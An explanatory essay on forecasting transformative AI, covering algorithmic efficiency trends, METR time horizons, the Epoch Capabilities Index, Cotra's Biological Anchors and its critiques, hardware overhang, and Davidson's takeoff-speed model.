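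Slower compute growth would also slow this kind of efficiency growth. The earlier example assumed that efficiency kept growing 3x a year after compute growth fell from 5x to 1.5x a year, which put a milestone 4.59 years away. Suppose instead that some of the 3x came from an innovation with the transformer's ratio of 1.33. That innovation would contribute 1.7x a year (5^0.33) when compute grows 5x a year, but only 1.14x (1.5^0.33) when compute grows 1.5x. If the other sources of progress stayed the same, total efficiency growth would fall to about 2x a year, and the milestone would be 6.2 years away.

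Holding compute constant has an even larger effect. Using the paper's earlier figures, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 with the 155-fold gain that the same innovations would have given at a fixed 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Most of the 155-fold gain also comes from the one-time switch to the transformer.

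However, Forethought leaves open the possibility that progress at constant compute will be fast in future. Each increase in scale may make new methods worthwhile, and researchers may not have thoroughly explored the ones available at today's scale. If so, the record at smaller scales is a poor guide to whether future progress will be fast or slow. Forethought also argues that a legal limit on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than a steady 3x annual efficiency gain implies, because many improvements would be worth less below the limit.

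### Gains that shrink

Some methods help less as models get larger. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training. Developers of the newer optimizers had mostly claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. In these tests, the best optimizers trained models with 0.1 billion parameters 1.4 times faster than AdamW, but models with 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times faster.

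Many of the original claims for new optimizers came from comparisons with a poorly tuned version of AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied training recipe doubled its speed on a small model, a gain as large as those claimed for many new optimizers. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse late in training, so stopping a test early might lead researchers to choose the wrong one.

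In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Semenov and colleagues found almost the same ranking of optimizers for models with 124 million and 210 million parameters. The larger model was less than twice the size of the smaller one, so their result can't rule out that the gains shrink gradually as models grow. The two teams also disagree about which optimizers are best, and Wen and colleagues think this is largely because they processed more text in each training step.

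Sanderson and colleagues trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters to test whether gains grow or shrink with model size. They expected rotary encoding and LayerNorm to help equally at every scale, but the gain from rotary encoding fell from 1.87x on the smaller model to 1.35x on the larger one, and the gain from LayerNorm fell from 1.84x to 1.42x. Sparse attention and multi-query attention, which they expected to need more compute to be useful, reduced the smaller model's efficiency to 0.52x and 0.67x but left the larger model's nearly unchanged.

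This fits the idea that a useful method can look harmful at small scale, but the tests never reached a scale where either method clearly helped. The published results are also inconsistent. Both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline on the larger model, which should give gains of at least 1x under the paper's definition, but the paper reports 0.96x and 0.93x.

### Gains from post-training

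Besides lowering a model's loss, developers can make it more capable with methods applied after initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser, improving its prompts or having it choose among several answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed these methods. Most improved performance on a benchmark by as much as increasing training compute more than 5x would, and some by as much as increasing it more than 20x. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

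These figures come from existing results rather than new experiments, and each applies only to the tasks its method was tested on. For example, a browser may help greatly with factual questions but not at all with a proof. Multiplying the gains together would therefore be even less reliable than it was for the transformer's components.

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because a better method may reach scores that the old one could never reach. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how to train models to solve mathematical problems. They measured the share of attempts that succeeded on problems held out from training, and fitted this curve:

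R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the success rate after using compute C, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling the method approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible improvement, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If an old method has a ceiling of 0.52 and a new one reaches 0.55, no amount of compute lets the old method match it, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value.

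Making the final calculations more precise did raise the ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61. It reduced small mismatches between the software that generated answers and the software that used them to train the model. But once Khatri and colleagues had combined all their preferred methods, removing this one made little difference to a model with eight billion parameters, so its value, like that of Gundlach's transformer components, depended on the rest of the system.

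Nobody has measured whether the overall gain from reasoning training grows with scale. Forethought thinks it probably does, because training can only reward a model that sometimes succeeds, and small models stop improving at a lower level of performance. Khatri and colleagues' results support this. A larger model outperformed the eight-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, though this comparison leaves out the extra compute needed to pretrain the larger model. If Forethought is right, the roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models may understate the gain from the method now.

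### Whether discovery takes large computers

Slower compute growth could also make new methods harder to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing resources used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter took a negligible number of operations to develop because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

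Barnett's totals exclude failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so the actual compute used was higher. But researchers with less compute might have used it more carefully. The study also covers only published methods in open models, and unpublished methods at the leading companies may have required much larger experiments. Gundlach's experiments also leave out unpublished methods.

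The transformer took little compute to discover, even though its gains depend on scale. Barnett estimates that its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for all the models in their paper, on one machine with eight chips. Its advantage was already large at that scale. By contrast, Gundlach's formula gives the Chinchilla correction a gain of only 1.2x at 10²⁰ operations. Researchers limited to small experiments could easily have missed it or dismissed it as noise.

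Developers can partly avoid this problem by extrapolating from smaller runs. Khatri and colleagues found that some reinforcement-learning methods that looked better with little compute did worse with more, but that researchers could often spot this early from the methods' performance curves. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours closely predicted results at 16,000, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 predicted the result at 100,000. These are only twofold extrapolations, so they don't show that a laboratory with a few chips could identify the best method for a frontier model.

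*Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes an automated search for new methods that also begins with small tests. It tries candidates on small amounts of training data and fully trains only those that pass. A complete search for language-model pretraining methods took thousands of GPU-hours, far less than Khatri and colleagues' largest single run. Such a search could still reject a method whose advantage appears only at larger scale, because the method would fail the early tests.

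Developing an algorithmic innovation also takes more compute than it used to. Barnett found that the compute used for each one grew about 2.5x a year, excluding innovations that needed a negligible amount. If that growth continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take about 10²⁴ operations to develop, more than ten thousand times as many as the transformer did.

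## Capability trend lines and the changes in their slope

Forecasters can also extrapolate capability directly, without modeling compute or algorithms. They plot each model's measured ability against its release date, fit a line and read off when it reaches a chosen level. The line reflects every method developers use, published or secret, so forecasters don't have to estimate each one's contribution. The weakness is that the slope can change. On several widely used measures, it became steeper around 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

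### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works. METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that length is a useful measure because agents struggle more with stringing together many actions than with single steps.

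*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between one second and 30 hours. One very short task is to pick out the shell script from a list of four files. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean time of its successful attempts, though the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks.

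Each model then tries each task about eight times, and the team fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which p is 50%), β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the benchmark scale. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 3.2 hours, a fifth of that length, which is a typical ratio. Then β is about 0.86, and the model's predicted chance of success is 88% on a 1.6-hour task and 12% on a 160-hour task.

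Finally, the team plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, which represents exponential growth in the horizon. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together and leave the slope largely unchanged.

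### How the Epoch Capabilities Index differs

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method as the Rosetta Stone paper, in which a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. It doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans.

Only the gaps between ECI scores matter, so Epoch AI can choose the scale's zero and unit freely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. The rule comes from the models in METR's sample, so it converts one scale into the other but is not independent evidence for either.

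### Current values and doubling times

Most of these figures come from METR's chart, as summarised in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The values for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview come from METR's later updates.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
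| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced some flawed tasks, added longer ones and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. In the new estimates, horizons doubled every 89 days among models released since 2024. For the period since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days with the old tasks to 131 with the new ones. Most of that change comes from the choice of tasks, since the models were no better than before. In March 2026, after publishing the 89-day figure, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

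A doubling time of about four months is now the more common estimate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives that figure for METR's chart before its latest update. METR published the update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

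The choice of doubling time matters even over short periods. Going from 16 hours to 167 hours, about one month of full-time work, takes 3.4 doublings. The table counts from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart.

| Doubling time | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 23 months | April 2028 |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | June 2027 |
| 89 days | 10 months | March 2027 |

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had to decide which trend to extend when she forecast the longest horizon any model would reach in 2026. The best model in January had a horizon of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up, and put her 80th percentile at 40 hours. Extending the trend from Opus 4.5 would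 have given about 49 hours with a doubling every four months, or about 115 hours with a doubling every 89 days. Opus 4.6 then reached an estimated 12 hours in February, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the apparent speed-up was real using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools.

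Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Five others curved upwards, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Another allowed one sudden change of slope if the data supported it. The last had separate lines for reasoning models and all others, each with its own level and slope.

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on models released after those used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of the data (for the ECI, models up to June 2024), predicted the later results, then added the next model and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by the average size of their errors over the following six months. It also removed observations in turn to check whether the curves' ranking depended on any of them.

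The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index showed strong evidence of acceleration, and on these measures the two separate lines performed best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. No other new method has such well-documented effects on capability trends. On WeirdML, however, a single straight line fitted best.

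Other accelerating curves predicted some of the measures about as well, so Epoch AI couldn't establish a precise growth rate. It also separated reasoning models from the rest after seeing how well reasoning models did, which a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have done. Within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning, and spent more compute on each answer, so the data can't show how much each change contributed.

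WeirdML may be an exception because developers haven't trained models for its unusual conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may have sped up less.

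The break greatly changed the extrapolated dates. When Kwa and colleagues extended the whole trend since 2019, they expected a one-month horizon around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Extending only the 2024–2025 trend put much of the probability in 2027 and some in late 2026. They had little confidence in the shorter trend, which relied on seven frontier models.

If some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others, the trend could falsely appear to accelerate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found this unevenness in results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

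The acceleration was probably larger than it looks, because the later progress was in the harder range. On METR's figures, the tenfold increase from GPT-4 to o1 took 21 months, even though most of it was in the easy range. The eightfold increase from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5 took less than a year.

### A jump or a steeper slope

A one-off jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time, while a steeper slope brings distant milestones forward by more, as in the earlier worked example. Suppose the ECI was rising by 7 points a year, half of Epoch AI's recent estimate, before a new method arrived. The table shows the years left until two milestones.

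| Points to the milestone | Old trend | 7-point jump | Slope doubled to 14 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 70 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4.5 |

When both happen, the jump adds only six months of progress, because the faster trend would have covered those 7 points in half the time.

A one-time jump in scores and a lasting increase in slope can look almost the same at first. If the old trend was 7 points a year, a 7-point jump and a doubled slope both put the newest model 7 points above the old line a year after the new method appears. Six months later, the two still differ by only 3.5 points. Companies release only a few record-setting models a year, and their scores scatter around the trend line. If the scatter is typically 3 points, a slope estimated from five models spread over a year would have a 95% margin of error of about 7 points a year, so an apparent slope of 14 might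 really be 7. Ten models spread over two years would narrow the margin to about 3.

It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic's progress since late 2025 reflects a single jump, a steeper trend, or both. dprkay thinks the company's internal scores could reflect a jump with its Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, whereas METR estimates that progress became 1.9 times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump could explain the scores of public models alone, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule it out.

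A steeper slope may also be temporary, and then it has the same effect as a jump spread over several years. If the ECI rose by 14 points a year for two years and then returned to 7, all milestones beyond that period would arrive two years earlier than on the old trend, however distant they were. Kokotajlo suspects that reasoning training would slow once it took up most of a company's training compute, which implies something like this. A forecaster who extended the 14-point slope indefinitely would predict dates that are too early, and the error would be larger for more distant milestones.

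### Too few long tasks

METR can locate a model's 50% point accurately only if the model fails at enough tasks. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. It now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, which is more than the gap between 16 hours and a working month. Cotra adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. The critic Gary Marcus says in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview was also not far above the trend on the broader ECI.

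These doubts apply much more to the newest models than to the break in 2024, which also appears in the ECI and the mathematics index. METR has since added longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Ten successful attempts at a 167-hour task would take 1,670 hours, about two-thirds of all the human time Kwa and colleagues recorded for their study.

### Success half the time

Marcus also objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability, and he considers unreliability the main problem with current AI. METR replies that the trend hardly depends on the success rate. In the 2025 study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. But the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a forecaster who requires 80% success should add 2 to 2.6 doublings, or eight to ten months if horizons double every four months.

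Requiring near-perfect reliability would add much more time. If the curve in the earlier example held that far, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of less than five minutes at 99%. Reaching 99% success on tasks of any given length would then take about two and a half years longer than reaching 50%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

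GPT-5's 50% success rate on tasks near its horizon is an average over tasks that differ widely in reliability. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A company could safely delegate the reliable third if it could identify those tasks in advance.

### Well-specified tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that such tasks are too contrived to show whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Witkin also says that METR compared the models with a small and biased sample of people.

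A model's time horizon depends heavily on whose working times it is measured against. When Kwa and colleagues used real problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve them as the staff who maintained it. The models did as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A horizon measured against experienced staff would therefore be far shorter. If the ratio stayed constant, reaching a given horizon on that measure would take another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or nine to 17 months at four months per doubling.

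Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people can also distort the slope. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, horizons appeared to double about every 70 days. The estimates for the easiest tasks were probably too low, which would make weaker models' horizons look too short and later growth look too fast.

Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 features of messy real-world work, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. Outside software, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined areas such as self-driving and computer use, often with weaker data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of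 magnitude. If horizons double every four months, a thousandfold difference equals ten doublings, or more than three years of progress.

These replies are better evidence for the trend than for any particular date, and they cover only work whose success METR can measure. The November update included tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Horizons calculated from companies' everyday work are also far shorter. Naam estimates them at about nine minutes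 for Google and 16 for OpenAI at 80% success.

### No agreed horizon for transformative AI

Even a perfect trend line gives a date only for a chosen horizon. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for any task would do better than humans at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. They also noted that new employees often become productive after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job as they do. But Ngo's argument concerns tasks in general, while METR's horizon covers mainly software, and the researchers say only that they can't rule out that an AI with a one-month horizon would be transformative.

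Choosing a longer horizon changes the forecast date relatively little. A working year of 2,000 hours is twelve times as long as a working month, but reaching it takes only 3.6 more doublings. That is 14 months at four months per doubling, or about two years at the original rate. A forecaster who thinks transformative AI also requires judgment, or cooperation with other people, can't account for those abilities by choosing a longer horizon, because software tasks of any length don't measure them.

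Others expect AI to become able to complete tasks of any length, meaning an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches one, but hyperbolic growth does so on a specific date. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. Epoch AI's later test is more compatible with faster-than-exponential growth, which some forecasting models assume. Under that assumption, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so multiplying the remaining doublings by today's doubling time gives a date that is too late.

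## Models that turn algorithmic progress into arrival dates

A forecaster can estimate how much effective compute transformative AI requires and calculate when developers will have it, instead of choosing a time horizon. The first models to do this assumed that algorithms improve at a fixed rate, but in later models AI speeds up the research that improves algorithms, so the rate depends on how capable AI has become.

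### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra built the best known of these models in 2020, as a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asks in which year a developer could afford to train a transformative model. That happens once

affordable physical compute × algorithmic efficiency ≥ compute required with 2020 algorithms

Nobody could observe the right-hand side, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. If the brain shows that general intelligence is possible, the computation that went into producing it might indicate how much a machine needs. There are several ways to count that computation. A summary by Epoch AI lists six, which Cotra called anchors:

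| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
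| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The three neural-network anchors assume a model that does about as much computation per second of experience as a brain. They differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model. Cotra called this the effective horizon length and considered it her largest source of uncertainty. This differs from METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks a finished model can do.

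Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Cotra also assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years (1.26x to 1.41x a year), up to a limit that depends on the anchor. With these inputs, the model's probability of transformative AI was 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

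In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons were that AI might not have to do as much as she had thought to be transformative, that training on short tasks might be enough, and that the field had advanced surprisingly fast. The first two lower the compute requirement, so they bring the date forward even if algorithms improve no faster.

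### The algorithmic assumption in hindsight

Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, or about 1.7x a year. She chose a slower rate because, she reasoned, researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but can't directly reduce the compute needed for a transformative model that nobody has trained. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, and that she expected many readers to change her number.

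Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) attributes most of the model's error to its assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The post relies on John Crox's comparison of earlier assumptions with Epoch AI's later data. Algorithms improved about 3x a year, compared with the assumed rate of about 1.3x. Physical compute grew 3.6x a year, so effective compute grew 10.7x a year. According to the post, Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year.

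That last figure may be too high. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply out to growth of only about 2.4x a year, though she expected spending to grow faster before then. The table below shows how the choice of figure affects the assignment of blame. It assumes constant growth from 2020 and a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the size Astral Codex Ten mentions.

| Assumptions corrected | Date if expected growth was 2.4x | Date if expected growth was 3.6x |
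|---|---|---|
| None | 2051 | 2042 |
| Algorithms only | 2036 | 2033 |
| Physical compute only | 2038 | 2038 |
| Both | 2032 | 2032 |

The error in algorithms was larger either way, but with expected growth of 2.4x, which comes much closer to Cotra's published median, the error in physical compute mattered almost as much. Algorithms account for fifteen years, about seven of which come from Cotra's decision to slow the AlexNet rate. Leaving it at 1.7x would have given 2044.

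Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest to AlexNet being an easy target, for which researchers had already found most of the improvements. The small sample may matter just as much, since Hernandez and Brown had six data points. Erdil and Besiroglu's much larger dataset gave an estimate of 2.5x a year.

An error in the growth rate shifts the forecast date more in Cotra's model than in one that extrapolates past capability. In an extrapolation, a higher rate also raises the requirement, which helps offset the error. Cotra's requirement came from biology, so it doesn't change with the rate. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. Growing from the lowest median in her table to the highest takes 34 years at 2.4x a year, but less than 13 at 10.7x.

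Cotra's distribution should have reflected more of this uncertainty. It gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving by the median date forecast in early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, had criticised the model for using single values for the growth rates instead of ranges, and guessed that algorithms would improve faster than it assumed.

Astral Codex Ten describes it as encouraging that corrected inputs produce a date of about 2032, in line with current opinion. But current opinion could also be wrong, so this agreement does not make the date a successful prediction. Observed growth rates test only the left-hand side of Cotra's inequality, because the right-hand side cannot be tested until transformative AI arrives.

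### The new-paradigm objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the method would have failed even with accurate inputs. The essay begins with an imaginary conversation with Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose 1988 book compared computers with brains and projected strong AI for around 2010. Yudkowsky argues that the amount of computation a brain does is little guide to how much a machine with a different design needs. A new paradigm could change the requirement altogether, which a steady rate of efficiency growth can't represent. A design getting a few per cent cheaper each year doesn't explain why nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but many people could by 1920.

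Yudkowsky also argued that this error makes the forecast too late. If deep learning would not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, researchers would keep looking for something better and would probably find it sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the dispute, rated the argument about new paradigms as one of his two most persuasive.

Cotra's defenders can reply, as Yudkowsky's imagined opponents do in his essay, that the model describes one unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so its date is a soft upper limit and a new paradigm could only make AI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky grants that this has some merit but maintains that a forecaster can learn very little from such a limit about when AI will arrive. Cotra had also considered breakthroughs that turn an impossible training run into a feasible one, although her forecast relies mostly on a steady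 rate of algorithmic progress.

The two sides still disagree about whether such a shift has happened. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective argues that scaling laws have mostly held since 2020 and that the one relevant change, reasoning models in 2024, was too small to count. It grants that Yudkowsky was right about the direction, but says the reason was that deep learning succeeded quickly. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that reasoning models are exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. Each earlier GPT generation used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than about ten times as much as GPT-4, so progress no longer followed training compute, the quantity Cotra had modelled.

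A reader of that reply estimated that letting models compute for longer before answering gave about two years of progress almost free. The reader doubts it can give much more, because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

In Cotra's model, a tenfold gain like Epoch AI's estimate for early reasoning models removes one of the twelve orders of magnitude. That saves 2.6 years at the growth rate she assumed and about one year at the rate that followed, but the compute requirement remains. The objection is stronger if reasoning training lets models do things that 2020 methods could not have achieved with any amount of compute. "Compute required with 2020 algorithms" would then have no finite value, which is also the case when methods have different ceilings, as Khatri and colleagues found.

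*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* also criticizes averaging the anchors. It argues that multiplying rough guesses works if each is accurate to within a factor of about two, but the anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, and one is calculated as if the average ancestor were a nematode worm. Astral Codex Ten replies that the extreme anchors cancel out and that the estimates barely change without them. The extreme anchors therefore did little harm to the median, but the middle ones could still be wrong.

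### Hardware overhang

A new paradigm would have its largest immediate effect if developers already owned much more hardware than their current methods use, which forecasters call a hardware overhang. Normally a developer has to wait for more chips before it can train a much larger model. With an overhang, it can apply a better method at large scale straight away, so capability jumps instead of rising along the trend.

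Suppose a company's last training run used a tenth of the compute it could put into a single run, and its researchers then discover a method that is ten times as efficient. The next run can use 100 times as much effective compute, which is 1.7 years of progress at the illustrative growth rate of 15x a year. If the new method's advantage also grows with scale, as the transformer's did over the LSTM, the efficiency gain roughly doubles at the larger size and the jump is worth 2.0 years.

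The figure of a tenth has some support. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went to experiments, including the ones that find and test new methods, so a company would have to give up those experiments to use the overhang.

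The jump would be larger if the method worked on existing chips, needed little testing at scale and didn't depend on data developers hadn't yet collected. A long delay in training could also enlarge it. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3x a year. If a rule stopped larger training runs for two years while the stock kept growing at that rate, companies would have about eleven times as much hardware by the end.

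The jump would be small if developers already trained at close to their maximum scale, or if the method needed more compute than anyone had. Cunningham and his co-authors illustrate the second case with an extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because T is still 10. Doubling T then gives 400, compared with 200 if A had stayed at 10. Here the better algorithm has no effect until compute grows, which is the reverse of a hardware overhang.

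An overhang can also be used up slowly, as happened with the transformer. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ operations, some 2,500 times as many as the transformer's inventors had used three years earlier. Much of the hardware could have been available sooner, but companies had to learn how to scale the method and decide that it was worth the money, though they would probably need less persuading now.

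### Davidson's compute-centric model

Cotra's model leaves out any help that AI gives to AI research. Tom Davidson added it in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which keeps the idea of a compute requirement but lets the requirement vary by task, so that easy tasks need less effective compute to automate than hard ones. In Davidson's central estimate, AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, and AI able to do 20% would need 100 times as much as AI able to do 1%.

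The model then simulates a feedback loop. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, including tasks in chip design and algorithm research. Investors also put in more money as AI becomes more valuable. The automation and the investment both make effective compute grow faster, which automates further tasks.

The loop has a large effect on takeoff speed. At the original version's starting rate of 2.5x a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take ten years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected AI to go from doing 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing 100% in about three years, and to be significantly superhuman within another year. The loop had a smaller effect on the arrival date, relative to the total wait, because little feedback occurs before AI can do useful research. According to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, the loop moved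 the median from 2053 to 2043.

Crox's update of the model with Epoch AI's growth rates moves the date of full automation from 2040 to about 2030. The higher growth rates alone move it to late 2034. The update also assumes that the systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This assumption cuts the compute requirement from 10³⁶ operations to about 2 × 10³², and on its own moves the date to 2032. The growth rates are based on measurements, but little data supports the 2.5% figure, which moves the date at least as far.

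Later modellers have mostly kept the feedback from AI automation to AI progress but replaced the biologically based estimates of the compute requirement. Kokotajlo, for example, used his own estimates, and the AI Futures Model treats the automation of coding and the automation of research as separate stages.

### The research equation

Feedback from AI to research doesn't have to cause runaway growth. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a contest between self-improvement, which adds research capacity, and diminishing returns, which make each further improvement harder to find. Economists represent the contest with an equation adapted from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation:

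growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

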